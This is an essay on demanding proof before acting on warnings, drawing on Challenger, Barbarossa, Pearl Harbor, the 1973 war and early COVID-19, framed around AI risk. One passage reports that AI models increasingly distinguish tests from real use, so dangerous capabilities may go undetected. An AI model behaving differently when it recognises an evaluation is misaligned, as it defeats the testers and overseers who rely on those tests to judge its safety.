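# Demanding conclusive evidence before acting on warnings of AI danger

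## What does it mean to demand conclusive evidence before acting on a warning?

A warning is a judgement that a harmful event may be coming, passed to someone who can act on it. People who receive warnings often answer that they need proof first. Heads of government have said this about invasions, and health officials about epidemics. The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers warn that the most capable systems could help people make weapons or could escape human control. "We need proof" can mean several things. Some are sensible, but others demand evidence that even a true warning could not provide.

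A well-documented example comes from the evening of 27 January 1986, the night before NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26 °F (−3 °C). Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53 °F (12 °C). Cold rubber is hard and slow to fill a gap. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 °F.

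People on both ends of that call later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Someone had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. His evidence was one cold flight, in January 1985, after which he had found grease between the seals blackened by escaping hot gas. Someone else pointed out that an October 1985 flight, launched at 75 °F (24 °C), had also leaked soot. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved, but had none to show. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour and came back in favour of launching. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people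 aboard.

Boisjoly told the commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting by saying the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who first presented the recommendation to wait and then changed his position, remembered the same demand: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw why they couldn't. Five of the seals did not fail that morning, so the engineers could not have proved that they all would. The true claim was that cold made a failure more likely, and no amount of evidence for that claim would prove that the motor would fail. Forty years later, Brian Russell, a former program manager at Thiokol, said in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned*: "It's impossible to prove that it's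 unsafe."

The managers' account is a little different. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, and he cited tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had deliberately cut pieces out of it. So he had an argument that the flight was safe, though a poor one, and the demand for proof may not have decided the matter alone. All of this testimony comes from people who knew how the flight had ended.

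Boisjoly's warning was ambiguous, meaning the evidence fitted both a real danger and a harmless explanation. Soot after a cold launch could mean that cold weakens the seal, but soot after a warm launch too could mean that seals leak a bit at any temperature and still hold. A warning is unambiguous when the people judging it think the evidence leaves no harmless explanation, though they can be wrong. Military doctrine has its own categories for cases in between.

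### Four things that "we need proof" can mean

Someone who responds to a warning by asking for proof may simply think the danger is improbable, and the way to answer them is to argue about the odds. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, gave no odds. The closest he came was to say that the launch would be "away from goodness" in the data he had.

The recipient of a warning may also accept its probability estimate but doubt the basis for it. Intelligence analysts call the quality of that basis "analytic confidence," as distinct from the probability itself. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) gives the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning an election at 50 percent. The analyst may have done a rigorous study that shows an even race, or may know nothing about the race. To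 keep the two ideas separate, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) also requires them to describe likelihood in words from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. The rule against combining the two has a practical purpose, since the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions showed they were confused by assessments that did so.

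An analyst can think a claim is very probable and still have low confidence in that judgement. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser, drawing on Hayden's memoir, write that he had no real doubt that the building was part of a weapons program. But he could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a bomb, so he could give the judgement only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that the United States would not strike.

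Low confidence in an estimate has no direct role in classical decision theory, since a 50 percent estimate justifies the same bet whether it rests on much evidence or little. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but still think the evidence behind an estimate matters in politics, because many people hold that a government should not impose harm without concrete justification. In a separate article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that statements of confidence are most helpful when they indicate how much new information might change an estimate. That seems the right test for a delay. Low confidence is a reason to wait another week only if the information collected in that week could change the estimate substantially. It was no reason to wait in Boisjoly's case if the decision had to be made by half past nine the next morning, because his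 missing data were not going to arrive by then.

A third possible meaning concerns the standard of evidence, which is how strong the evidence must be before someone takes a given measure. That standard depends on the measure as much as on the danger. Evidence too weak to justify bombing al-Kibar could still have justified watching it more closely. A criminal court requires both a high probability of guilt and a solid basis for believing in it, because the penalty is severe. Postponing a launch to a warmer day is a much less serious step than imprisonment or an air strike, which suggests a lower standard. But how serious the delay would be was itself in dispute that night. A commission investigator later quoted a NASA manager as objecting that under Thiokol's rule "we won't be able to launch until April".

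The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence, those who say a thing is dangerous or those who say it is safe. It matters most when neither side can prove its case, because then whoever carries the burden loses. NASA's launch reviews had always placed it on the contractor, who had to show that the rocket was ready to fly. Robert Lund, the contractor's vice president of engineering, said that on the call the night before the Challenger launch "the roles kind of switched". Nobody had announced a new rule, and he said he hadn't noticed the switch until days later. Under the precautionary principle, lack of full certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm.

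### False alarms and misses

Whoever acts on a warning can go wrong in one of two ways, depending on whether the danger turns out to be real.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone acts on the warning** | The harm is avoided or smaller | False alarm |
| **Nobody acts on the warning** | Miss | Nothing happens, at no cost |

A false alarm means acting on a danger that was not real, and a miss means failing to act on one that was. With the evidence held fixed, a rule that produces fewer of one usually produces more of the other. Suppose an office receives 100 warnings a year, of which 10 are real. The evidence is weak for 60 warnings (2 of them real), middling for 30 (4 real), and strong for 10 (4 real). If the office acts only on strong warnings, it has 6 false alarms and 6 misses. If it also acts on the middling ones, misses fall to 2 and false alarms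 rise to 32. If it acts on every warning, it has no misses and 90 false alarms. If it insists on proof, and even the strong warnings fall short of proof, it has no false alarms and misses all 10 real dangers.

Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A leader who asks for a high standard of evidence in order to avoid mistakes will act on fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. To reduce both errors, the office needs evidence that better separates real dangers from imaginary ones, which is the legitimate reason to collect more before deciding. Whether catching 4 more dangers is worth 26 extra false alarms depends on how much harm each error does, and a later calculation compares these harms.

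### "No evidence of danger" and "evidence of no danger"

Someone who receives a warning, asks for proof and gets none may go further and conclude that the danger isn't there. Statisticians warn against this with the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used as the title of a 1995 paper. How informative a negative result is depends on the test's power, the chance that it finds an effect when one exists. *Replication of null results* notes that a study with the usual 80 percent power will miss a real effect 20 percent of the time, and a weaker study will miss it more often. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that a rule letting researchers infer "no effect" from every non-significant result would have a high rate of misses.

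Suppose that 30 out of 100 products are dangerous, and that a test never flags a safe one (again, the numbers are made up). A test with 80 percent power flags 24 of the dangerous products and passes the other 6, along with the 70 safe ones. A product that passes then has a 6 in 76 chance of being dangerous, or about 8 percent, which is much lower than the original 30 percent. A test with 20 percent power flags only 6 of the dangerous products and passes 24, so a product that passes still has a 24 in 94 chance of being dangerous, or about 26 percent. The slogan is therefore a little too strong, because a clean result is always some evidence of safety, although a clean result from a weak test is very little evidence.

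The shuttle's earlier flights were a weak test in this way. They had all come back, but none had flown with O-rings colder than 53 °F, so they provided very little evidence about how the O-rings would perform at 26 °F.

Weak tests can also overstate a danger, as when the evidence is a few striking positive findings from small studies. Small studies detect only large effects, and *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* explains that when researchers report only the effects they detect, the published average is larger than the true effect.

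The same caution applies to tests of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the research for governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the risk isn't necessarily low when red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, find nothing. Flaws often escape testers, especially those with limited access or resources. They add that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish a test from real use, which could leave a dangerous capability undetected before release. The test would then have less power than the testers realized.

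### When asking for proof is reasonable

There are still sensible reasons to demand conclusive evidence. Most precautions have downsides, which often fall on people other than those who gave the warning. Many warnings are also wrong, and an organisation that stopped for each one would get little done. Thiokol's engineers were right about the cold before the Challenger launch, but engineers on other launches presumably had worries that came to nothing, and no presidential commission investigates those.

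*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a disagreement among scholars about how far to trust the judgements of national security officials. Political psychologists often claim that these officials are consistently overconfident, while others argue that professional cultures which discourage analytic risk make them underconfident. A leader who presses for evidence is correcting a real bias if the psychologists are right, but is pushing analysts who already hedge to hedge more if the others are right. ODNI's standards seem meant to prevent the second problem, since they tell analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to lower the risk of being wrong.

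The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the usual example of too little scepticism. The Bush administration publicly justified it as a way to stop Saddam Hussein from obtaining nuclear weapons. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that this claim relied on circumstantial evidence, which analysts interpreted in the light of his past behaviour, and that the published reports did not make clear how much depended on prior belief. "How do you know?" would have been a good question to ask in 2002. Unlike "prove it", it is a question an analyst can always answer truthfully, if only by admitting that the basis is thin.

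### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers. The capabilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt, and even entrench, measures that are useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The evidence is slow to emerge partly because researchers cannot yet reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and partly because much of what developers know from training and internal testing never becomes public. When developers hold the relevant information, a government that waits may not learn much unless it also requires disclosure.

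This is the trade-off between false alarms and misses, played out over time. The paper makes no policy recommendations, and its definition leaves open who has to prove what. At Thiokol, waiting for more evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground and protected the crew. In AI, development and release usually continue while people wait for evidence, because most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

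The burden of proof can also fall on those who claim a model is safe. In 2025 several developers had no proof that their new models were dangerous, but released them with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a fairly modest measure, since the models were still released. The same inconclusive tests might not have justified a ban, and someone who thought the risk grave enough might say they justified more than safeguards. So it is useful to ask of any warning what evidence should be enough for each possible action.

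## Did Stalin and other surprised leaders really wait for certainty?

On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers heard the demand for proof directly from the people they were warning. Records of the famous surprise attacks rarely include such a demand. A leader who had warnings and did nothing may have been sure they were false, or may have feared that acting on them would start the war, though historians often conclude that he was waiting to be sure. The most cited case is Joseph Stalin, who had months of warning before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa.

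### What Stalin had been told

There were many warnings of the German invasion. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, listed 84 that probably reached Soviet intelligence, according to Stine's (1974) review of his book *Codeword Barbarossa*. The CIA historian Donald Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87.

The warnings Stalin received were uneven in quality. On 29 December 1940 the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the USSR and would declare it in March. Hitler had signed the plan for Barbarossa only eleven days earlier. But the Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov points out in *Stalin's Missed Chance* that much of the report was wrong. The informant had not seen the order, and when Moscow asked for more, he said that the Germans expected to defeat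 Britain in the spring and then turn east. Hitler's directive called for beating the USSR before the war with Britain was over.

An unsigned narrative on the military history site Weapons and Warfare counts at least fourteen specific invasion dates that agents had reported and that had passed by the evening of 21 June, including 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June. Some of these reports may have been right when the agents sent them. Hitler had originally agreed to attack on 15 May, as Rossi (1949) describes in *The Russo-German Alliance*. He had also set eighteen successive dates for his attack on France and the Low Countries. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) lists Allied alerts for three of the seventeen dates that passed, and again for the real one in May 1940. A date that passes may only mean that the attacker has postponed, but it still makes the next report harder to believe.

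On 20 March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent the leadership a summary of the evidence. Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, wrote in his memoirs, quoted in Military Review, that its outline of possible German attacks matched the Barbarossa plan. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that reports that war would come that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

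Steury argues that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin's regime shot Proskurov in October 1941, while Golikov prospered. Meltyukhov is kinder to Golikov. He says the report's material was contradictory and included apparent news of Anglo-German talks, and that we know which parts were true only in hindsight.

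By June the reports were more specific. On 17 June Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, forwarded a report from an informant on the German air staff that preparations for an attack were complete. Stalin wrote on it, with an obscenity, that the man was a disinformer, not a source. Pavel Fitin, Merkulov's head of foreign intelligence, spoke to Stalin the same day. In a memoir published on Espionage History Archive, Fitin recalled walking home at dawn on 22 June, the day Germany invaded, still asking himself, "Is this really disinformation?"

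Czak (2014), in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, finds that the evidence was muddled and easy to discount until the beginning of June, when it became clear that Germany was about to invade. By then it was probably too late for the Soviet Union to respond without Germany noticing. Steury blames Stalin alone, arguing that the intelligence services served him well and he ignored them. Czak's reading seems the better guide to what a leader could have known in April, but it is less of an excuse for the last three weeks before the invasion.

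### The last evening

According to the Weapons and Warfare narrative, on the afternoon of 21 June Stalin told the commander of the Moscow district to bring the city's anti-aircraft defences to 75 percent of readiness, because "the situation is unsettled". At seven in the evening a Soviet spy inside the German embassy reported that the staff there expected war that night. A German deserter crossed the border and said the attack was hours away. Shortly before nine, Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, arrived with a draft order to put the border troops on high alert. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said they thought the man was telling the truth.

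The alert went out around midnight and told units not to give in to provocations. It reached many of them too late or not at all. When the attack began, Stalin at first called it the work of rogue generals and refused to order a counterattack until he heard officially from Berlin, according to Warfare History Network. By the time Moscow ordered one, the Germans held every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern end of the Carpathians, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, the opening chapter of a US Army history.

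### Lost in noise, or sure of the wrong story?

Most later writing on surprise attacks borrows its vocabulary from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A signal is a clue that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around it. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack but hard to tell from noise before it. On this account, surprised leaders lacked clear evidence, so those who asked for more were at least asking for what they needed. The Soviet reports of early 1941, with their wrong dates and rumours of peace talks, fit this description quite well.

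Whaley thought instead that German deception had given Stalin a clear but false account of the build-up. In February 1941 a German directive ordered commanders to pass off the troop movements, once they could no longer hide them, as training for an invasion of Britain. The high command then staged mock invasion preparations in France and Norway, which, as Ziemke describes in *Stalin Deceived*, invited several wrong but fairly reassuring conclusions. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that the troops are in the east to escape British bombing, though some may doubt that the letters are genuine. Another story was that Hitler had massed the army to extort concessions and would present an ultimatum before attacking. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels's staff spread a rumour that Hitler would demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine.

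The ultimatum story was effective because it explained the same facts as an invasion did. Suppose a leader thinks an ultimatum is nine times as likely as an attack. If Hitler would mass troops on the border in either case, no number of reports of massed troops should change those odds. Only signs that a bluff would not produce can change them. By June there were such signs. The Germans were removing their own barbed wire at the border, and saboteurs crossing it had orders to report to German units on Soviet soil if the army had moved by then. On 20 June the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were about to leave without finishing their loading and unloading. Stalin let them go because he thought that detaining them could give Hitler a pretext for war.

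Stalin also behaved as if he expected to negotiate. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS publicly denied the rumours of war, and on 18 June Goebbels noted in his diary that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had asked without success to visit Berlin. Many British officials shared the belief in Stalin's circle that Germany would issue an ultimatum, and they kept it even after seeing German war orders in decrypted messages.

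Stalin did demand strong evidence before some measures. He regarded general mobilisation as as good as starting a war, and a high standard for it was reasonable. On weaker evidence he let the army secretly move divisions west and camouflage its airfields. But he would not let the troops take up combat positions, which might have helped them most on 22 June, because he considered that a provocation too. According to Steury, the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky sees the whole forward deployment as a show of force meant to buy time for rearmament.

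Stalin seems to have been confident in his own explanation for most of the spring, and he insisted on proof only on the last night and the morning after. If that is right, stronger evidence of a build-up would not have changed his mind. His advisers would have done better to ask what he expected to see if he was wrong, though few of them were in a position to do so. Steury warns that historians may never settle the argument, because it depends on what Stalin believed.

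### Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter's own case, Pearl Harbor, fits her account better. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, which argues against military plans that depend on such a warning, describes what American commanders knew before Japan attacked the fleet there on 7 December 1941. On 27 November the Navy told them that Japan seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Three days later the Japanese fleet changed its radio call signs, and the carriers that sailed for Hawaii kept radio silence. Edward Layton, an intelligence officer with the American fleet, assumed they were still in home waters. The Navy also learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which often means a country expects to close its embassies within days, but did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii.

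At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The duty officer, Kermit Tyler, took them for American B-17 bombers coming from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

Copple concludes that the two commanders, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, had ample warning and waited for information that would remove the ambiguity. That may be too simple. They knew that war was close but not where it would start. Tyler was not waiting for proof either, because a harmless explanation had satisfied him. But he did not radio the aircraft to check, which would have taken almost no effort. American war games had also routinely opened with a Japanese carrier strike on Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 the senior naval commander in Hawaii had written that Japan's first blow would probably be an air attack there. The warnings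 were ambiguous, but the commanders did not need to wait for clearer ones before preparing for an attack that American forces had rehearsed.

### Israel in October 1973

Israel came closest to making the wait for certainty an official policy. Its plans assumed that Egypt's preparations would give 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough time to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Israel issued a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October 1973, and Egypt and Syria attacked the same day.

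The 48 hours of warning depended on knowing what to look for. Israeli intelligence had an informal checklist, "the Concept", according to which Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel from the air at long range and had enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli attacks deep inside Egypt. Egyptian doctrine also called for opening a war with a bombing campaign. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched the airfields and judged the Egyptian air force unready for any action before the winter. But Egypt had decided that its air force would lose too many planes in such a campaign, and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

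Egypt had also been holding an exercise near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so troops massing there in October looked normal. About a week before the attack, it announced that it was calling up reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it publicly released 20,000 of them. Israel's senior commanders did not realise that this was not an exercise until 5 October, when more infantry and munitions were already on their way to the canal.

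Copple points out that the Egyptian army did not need complete surprise, only enough contrary evidence to delay the Israeli call-up by two days. A defender who will move only on a clear warning makes this easy, since the attacker can succeed by keeping the evidence unclear. Israel's demand for clarity did real damage, and so did its confidence in a wrong theory of how Egypt would fight. Calling up some of the reserves a few days earlier would have guarded against both mistakes.

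### Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of 24 February 2022. Russian forces then moved towards the border in large numbers, and field hospitals were reported there on 19 February. France and Germany saw much the same build-up, but the invasion still surprised them. Copple attributes this to their refusal to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

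On that reading, the doubters thought a bluff was likelier because of their view of Putin's intentions, not because they were waiting for one more piece of evidence. Troops on a border fit a bluff very well, though field hospitals fit it less well. The doubters also had some reason for caution, since American and British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq nineteen years earlier. Still, the case shows that ambiguous evidence does not force everyone to wait. Washington and London reached a correct judgement months before anyone could have proved it, although one success is little evidence of how often the same judgement would be right.

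### Cases remembered because the attack came

People study these attacks because they happened. Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary* that research on warning concentrates on isolated failures. Whaley's statistics have a similar limit. Excluding the most extreme results, he found that between 1914 and 1967 attackers inflicted about five casualties for each one they suffered when they achieved surprise, and about one when they didn't. These figures give a fair idea of the harm a missed warning does in war, but not of how often warnings prove false, because a threatened attack that never came would not usually count as a battle. Whaley also cautioned that his sample grossly under-represents operations with neither surprise nor deception.

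Selection also affects the evidence within each case. Meltyukhov says the editors of the published Soviet documents tended to choose reports that later events confirmed, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Steury agrees with Murphy's overall argument but thinks Murphy counts too many things as warnings. For example, German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily connected with an attack on the USSR. Some of the 84 or 87 warnings may have been counted only because the invasion happened.

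Britain in the summer of 1940 is a useful comparison because it prepared for a German invasion that never came. Hitler set five dates for the landing between 15 August and 24 September. By August the British had more than 15 divisions on the east coast and only five on the south coast, where the Germans meant to land. Churchill accepted that the south coast was the target on 17 September, the same day Hitler postponed the operation indefinitely. Whaley thinks that an improvised landing in June might well have succeeded, and that delay helped the British because they strengthened their defences faster than the Germans could prepare. Acting on the warning may therefore have helped prevent the attack, yet the warning would count as a false alarm if judged only by whether an attack followed.

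## Why did governments wait for proof that the new coronavirus spread between people?

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows people waiting for evidence more clearly than most surprise attacks do, because health officials said publicly, often daily, what they did not yet know. For most of January 2020 they lacked proof that the new virus passed from person to person. If people in the Chinese city of Wuhan were catching it only from animals at a market, closing the market would stop the outbreak, but if they were catching it from each other, it could spread through the city of 11 million and, with the Lunar New Year holiday approaching, across China and beyond.

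### The first two weeks

On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent its hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause linked to the Huanan Seafood Market. By the end of the next day the World Health Organization (WHO) had learned of the outbreak in three ways. Its China office read a public bulletin about 27 cases, its monitoring system picked up a translated news report, and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask for more information. This chronology comes from *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the response.

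Doctors already had some reason to suspect that the virus spread between people. In one family, the mother had been to the market, but her husband and son, who had similar chest scans, had not. The Panel judges that the evidence in December was not definitive, but that by the end of the month there were signs that spread between people was likely.

The Chinese authorities also had evidence that they did not publish. By 27 December a private laboratory had pieced together most of the virus's genome and told Wuhan officials that it closely resembled the virus behind SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), which had spread between people in 2003 and killed 774 of them. A government laboratory had the full genome by 2 January. The Associated Press report *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) describes a confidential order from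 China's National Health Commission that forbade laboratories to publish without permission. Commission officials later said that they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to make sure the results agreed. Zhang Yongzhen, who led a laboratory in Shanghai, warned the commission that the virus was "likely infectious", and on 11 January he published the sequence ahead of the authorities. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* reports that the Wuhan police had also reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus.

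On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, a woman who had flown in from Wuhan five days earlier. She could have caught the virus from an animal, but China was reporting only 41 cases, and such a small outbreak was unlikely to reach another country so soon. Many more people in Wuhan probably had the virus.

### What officials said on 14 January

The next day WHO made two statements that people have argued about since. At a press briefing, its officials said that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible", mainly within families, according to an early WHO timeline (WHO, 2020). WHO also posted a tweet saying that China's early inquiries had turned up "no clear evidence" of the virus passing between people. Both statements were accurate, but someone who read only the tweet could easily have taken it as evidence that there was no danger.

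On the same day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. A leaked memo of the meeting contains the sentence "clustered cases suggest that human-to-human transmission is possible", which is roughly what WHO had said at its briefing. The Chinese government acted on this possibility without warning the public. *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*, another Associated Press investigation, published by FOX 13 Seattle, describes 63 pages of instructions that told hospitals to open fever clinics and staff to wear protective gear, all marked as not for the internet. On 15 January the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) internally began its highest level of emergency response. That day Li Qun, the head of its emergency centre,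 told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

The government prepared every hospital in the country once it judged that spread between people was "possible", but it waited six days to warn the public. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in that time.

The official case count was reassuring, partly because it didn't grow. From 5 to 17 January, China CDC registered no new cases from local officials, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report these cases or national officials had failed to record them. The definition of a suspected case may also have kept the count low. Until 18 January, patients with the right symptoms but no link to the market or to a similar patient counted only if several days of antibiotics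 had failed to help them. That definition would have made market cases easier to find than cases that pointed to wider spread.

### Confirmation and a split committee

WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific reported evidence of limited human spread on 19 January. On 20 January the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan told the Chinese public on national television that the virus passed between people, and President Xi Jinping made his first public comments on the outbreak. The next day the regional office said that infections among health workers had strengthened the evidence. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, when it had recorded 581 cases and 17 deaths.

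WHO's Emergency Committee, a group of independent experts, met on 22 and 23 January to advise whether the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest alarm WHO could raise. By then the members all accepted that the virus could pass between people. But they split evenly, according to a timeline WHO (2020) later published, because several thought they still had too little information to choose between a full emergency and none. The rules had no intermediate level of warning. Member states had chosen those rules themselves. After SARS they revised the International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks, to set conditions that had to be met before WHO's director-general could declare an emergency.

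China had some of the missing information. After the genome came out, China took at least two more weeks to give WHO detailed data on patients. In a recorded meeting, WHO's representative in China, Gauden Galea, complained that his office got information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. WHO can't force a country to share data, and it publicly praised China, probably in the hope of getting more.

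The committee met again on 30 January and this time advised declaring an emergency, which the director-general did that day. There were 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. Eight of those cases came from person-to-person spread in Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States. Retrospective Chinese data suggest that the outbreak had grown 100- to 200-fold since 2 January.

### The first studies of transmission

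Two papers published in the last week of January gave the proof officials had been waiting for, and both described events from weeks earlier. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *A familial cluster of pneumonia associated with the 2019 novel coronavirus*, studied a family from Shenzhen, in southern China. Six of its members visited Wuhan from 29 December to 4 January, and five came back with the virus. None of them had been to a market or touched an animal there, though two had visited a sick relative in hospital. The strongest evidence was the case of a seventh member, a 63-year-old woman who had stayed in Shenzhen and caught the virus after several days with the returning travellers. An animal source in Wuhan could not easily explain her illness.

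All seven had come to the hospital by 15 January, and *The Lancet* published the paper on 24 January. Even then, Chan and colleagues said only that the findings were "consistent with" person-to-person transmission. One family is too small a sample to show whether an outbreak will keep growing. A virus can pass from a few patients to their relatives and then die out if each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person.

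Li, Guan and colleagues (2020) analysed the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan, using interviews with patients and their relatives to find out where each patient might have caught the virus. Of the 47 patients who fell ill before 1 January, 55 percent had a link to the Huanan market, compared with 8.6 percent of those who fell ill later. Li and colleagues estimated that cases doubled every 7.4 days and that each patient infected an average of 2.2 others, based on the dates up to 4 January when people without a market link fell ill. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure was 1.4 to 3.9, so the epidemic would have been growing even at the lower end. They concluded that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since the middle of December.

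These estimates were rough. The average gap between one person falling ill and the person they infected falling ill came from only six pairs of patients and an assumption taken from SARS. Johns Hopkins' *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia* notes that later studies found faster growth. If anything, the paper understated the danger.

The paper also shows that the mid-January reports had been misleading. In a notice from about 12 January, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), WHO reported no infections among health workers, but Li and colleagues found that seven had fallen ill between 1 and 11 January. WHO and the Chinese authorities may not have known this, because testing materials only reached Wuhan on 11 January. The first author, Li Qun, had said on television two weeks earlier that the risk of sustained spread was low. That doesn't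 show he knew better at the time, since the study used cases reported up to 22 January.

### Reasoning from SARS

A doctor in Wuhan could have suspected human spread without either study. The new virus was closely related to the SARS virus and caused a similar pneumonia, and some of the patients had never been near the market. SARS had reached 29 countries and territories in 2003 and infected many health workers. Assuming the new disease behaved the same way would have been a well-founded guess.

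WHO itself made this assumption when advising health workers. Between 10 and 12 January, while still reporting no clear evidence of human transmission, it advised them to protect themselves against droplets and contact with patients. It based the advice on experience with SARS and with MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), another coronavirus disease. This seems a sensible use of weak evidence, because wearing a mask and gloves on a hospital ward is a small burden if the guess is wrong.

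The Independent Panel would extend that reasoning to the whole response. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Panel's proposal to assume, in any outbreak of a new respiratory virus, that sustained human transmission will occur "unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise". In January 2020, this rule would have shifted the burden of proof from officials who suspected human spread to those who thought the virus would stay at the market. Because the proposal covers only respiratory viruses, it is much easier to defend than a general rule of acting on every alarm.

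By 1 January 2020, Taiwan and Hong Kong had both announced that they would screen travellers arriving from Wuhan, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The public evidence at that point was a bulletin about 27 cases of pneumonia. The Panel notes that many of the places that contained COVID-19 well had learned from recent outbreaks of SARS, MERS or Ebola. Checking passengers for fever is also cheap and easy to stop, so it takes much less evidence to justify than closing a border.

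The comparison with SARS was wrong about when people become infectious, though. People with SARS did not pass it on until several days after their symptoms began, so screening and isolation could contain it. The new virus also spread from people who had no symptoms yet and from some who never developed any, and fever checks missed them. MERS, another possible model, suggested a more limited outbreak. It spread between people in South Korea in 2015, but that outbreak ended after 185 cases. Someone who reasoned from MERS could have accepted human spread on 1 January and still expected it to stay limited.

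### The case for waiting in January

Some experts defend the officials who waited. Ray Yip, who founded the US CDC's office in China, told the Associated Press that Chinese leaders "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing", and that waiting until 20 January to raise the alarm was not unreasonable. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong and a co-author of the study of 425 cases, warned that a premature alarm can damage health officials' credibility, and the public might then ignore the next one.

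In June 2009, WHO declared an influenza pandemic that turned out much milder than many governments had prepared for. Critics, including members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and causing governments to waste money on vaccines and drugs. It is hard to tell how much this criticism affected the Emergency Committee in January 2020, since the members who thought it was too early to declare an emergency cited a lack of information.

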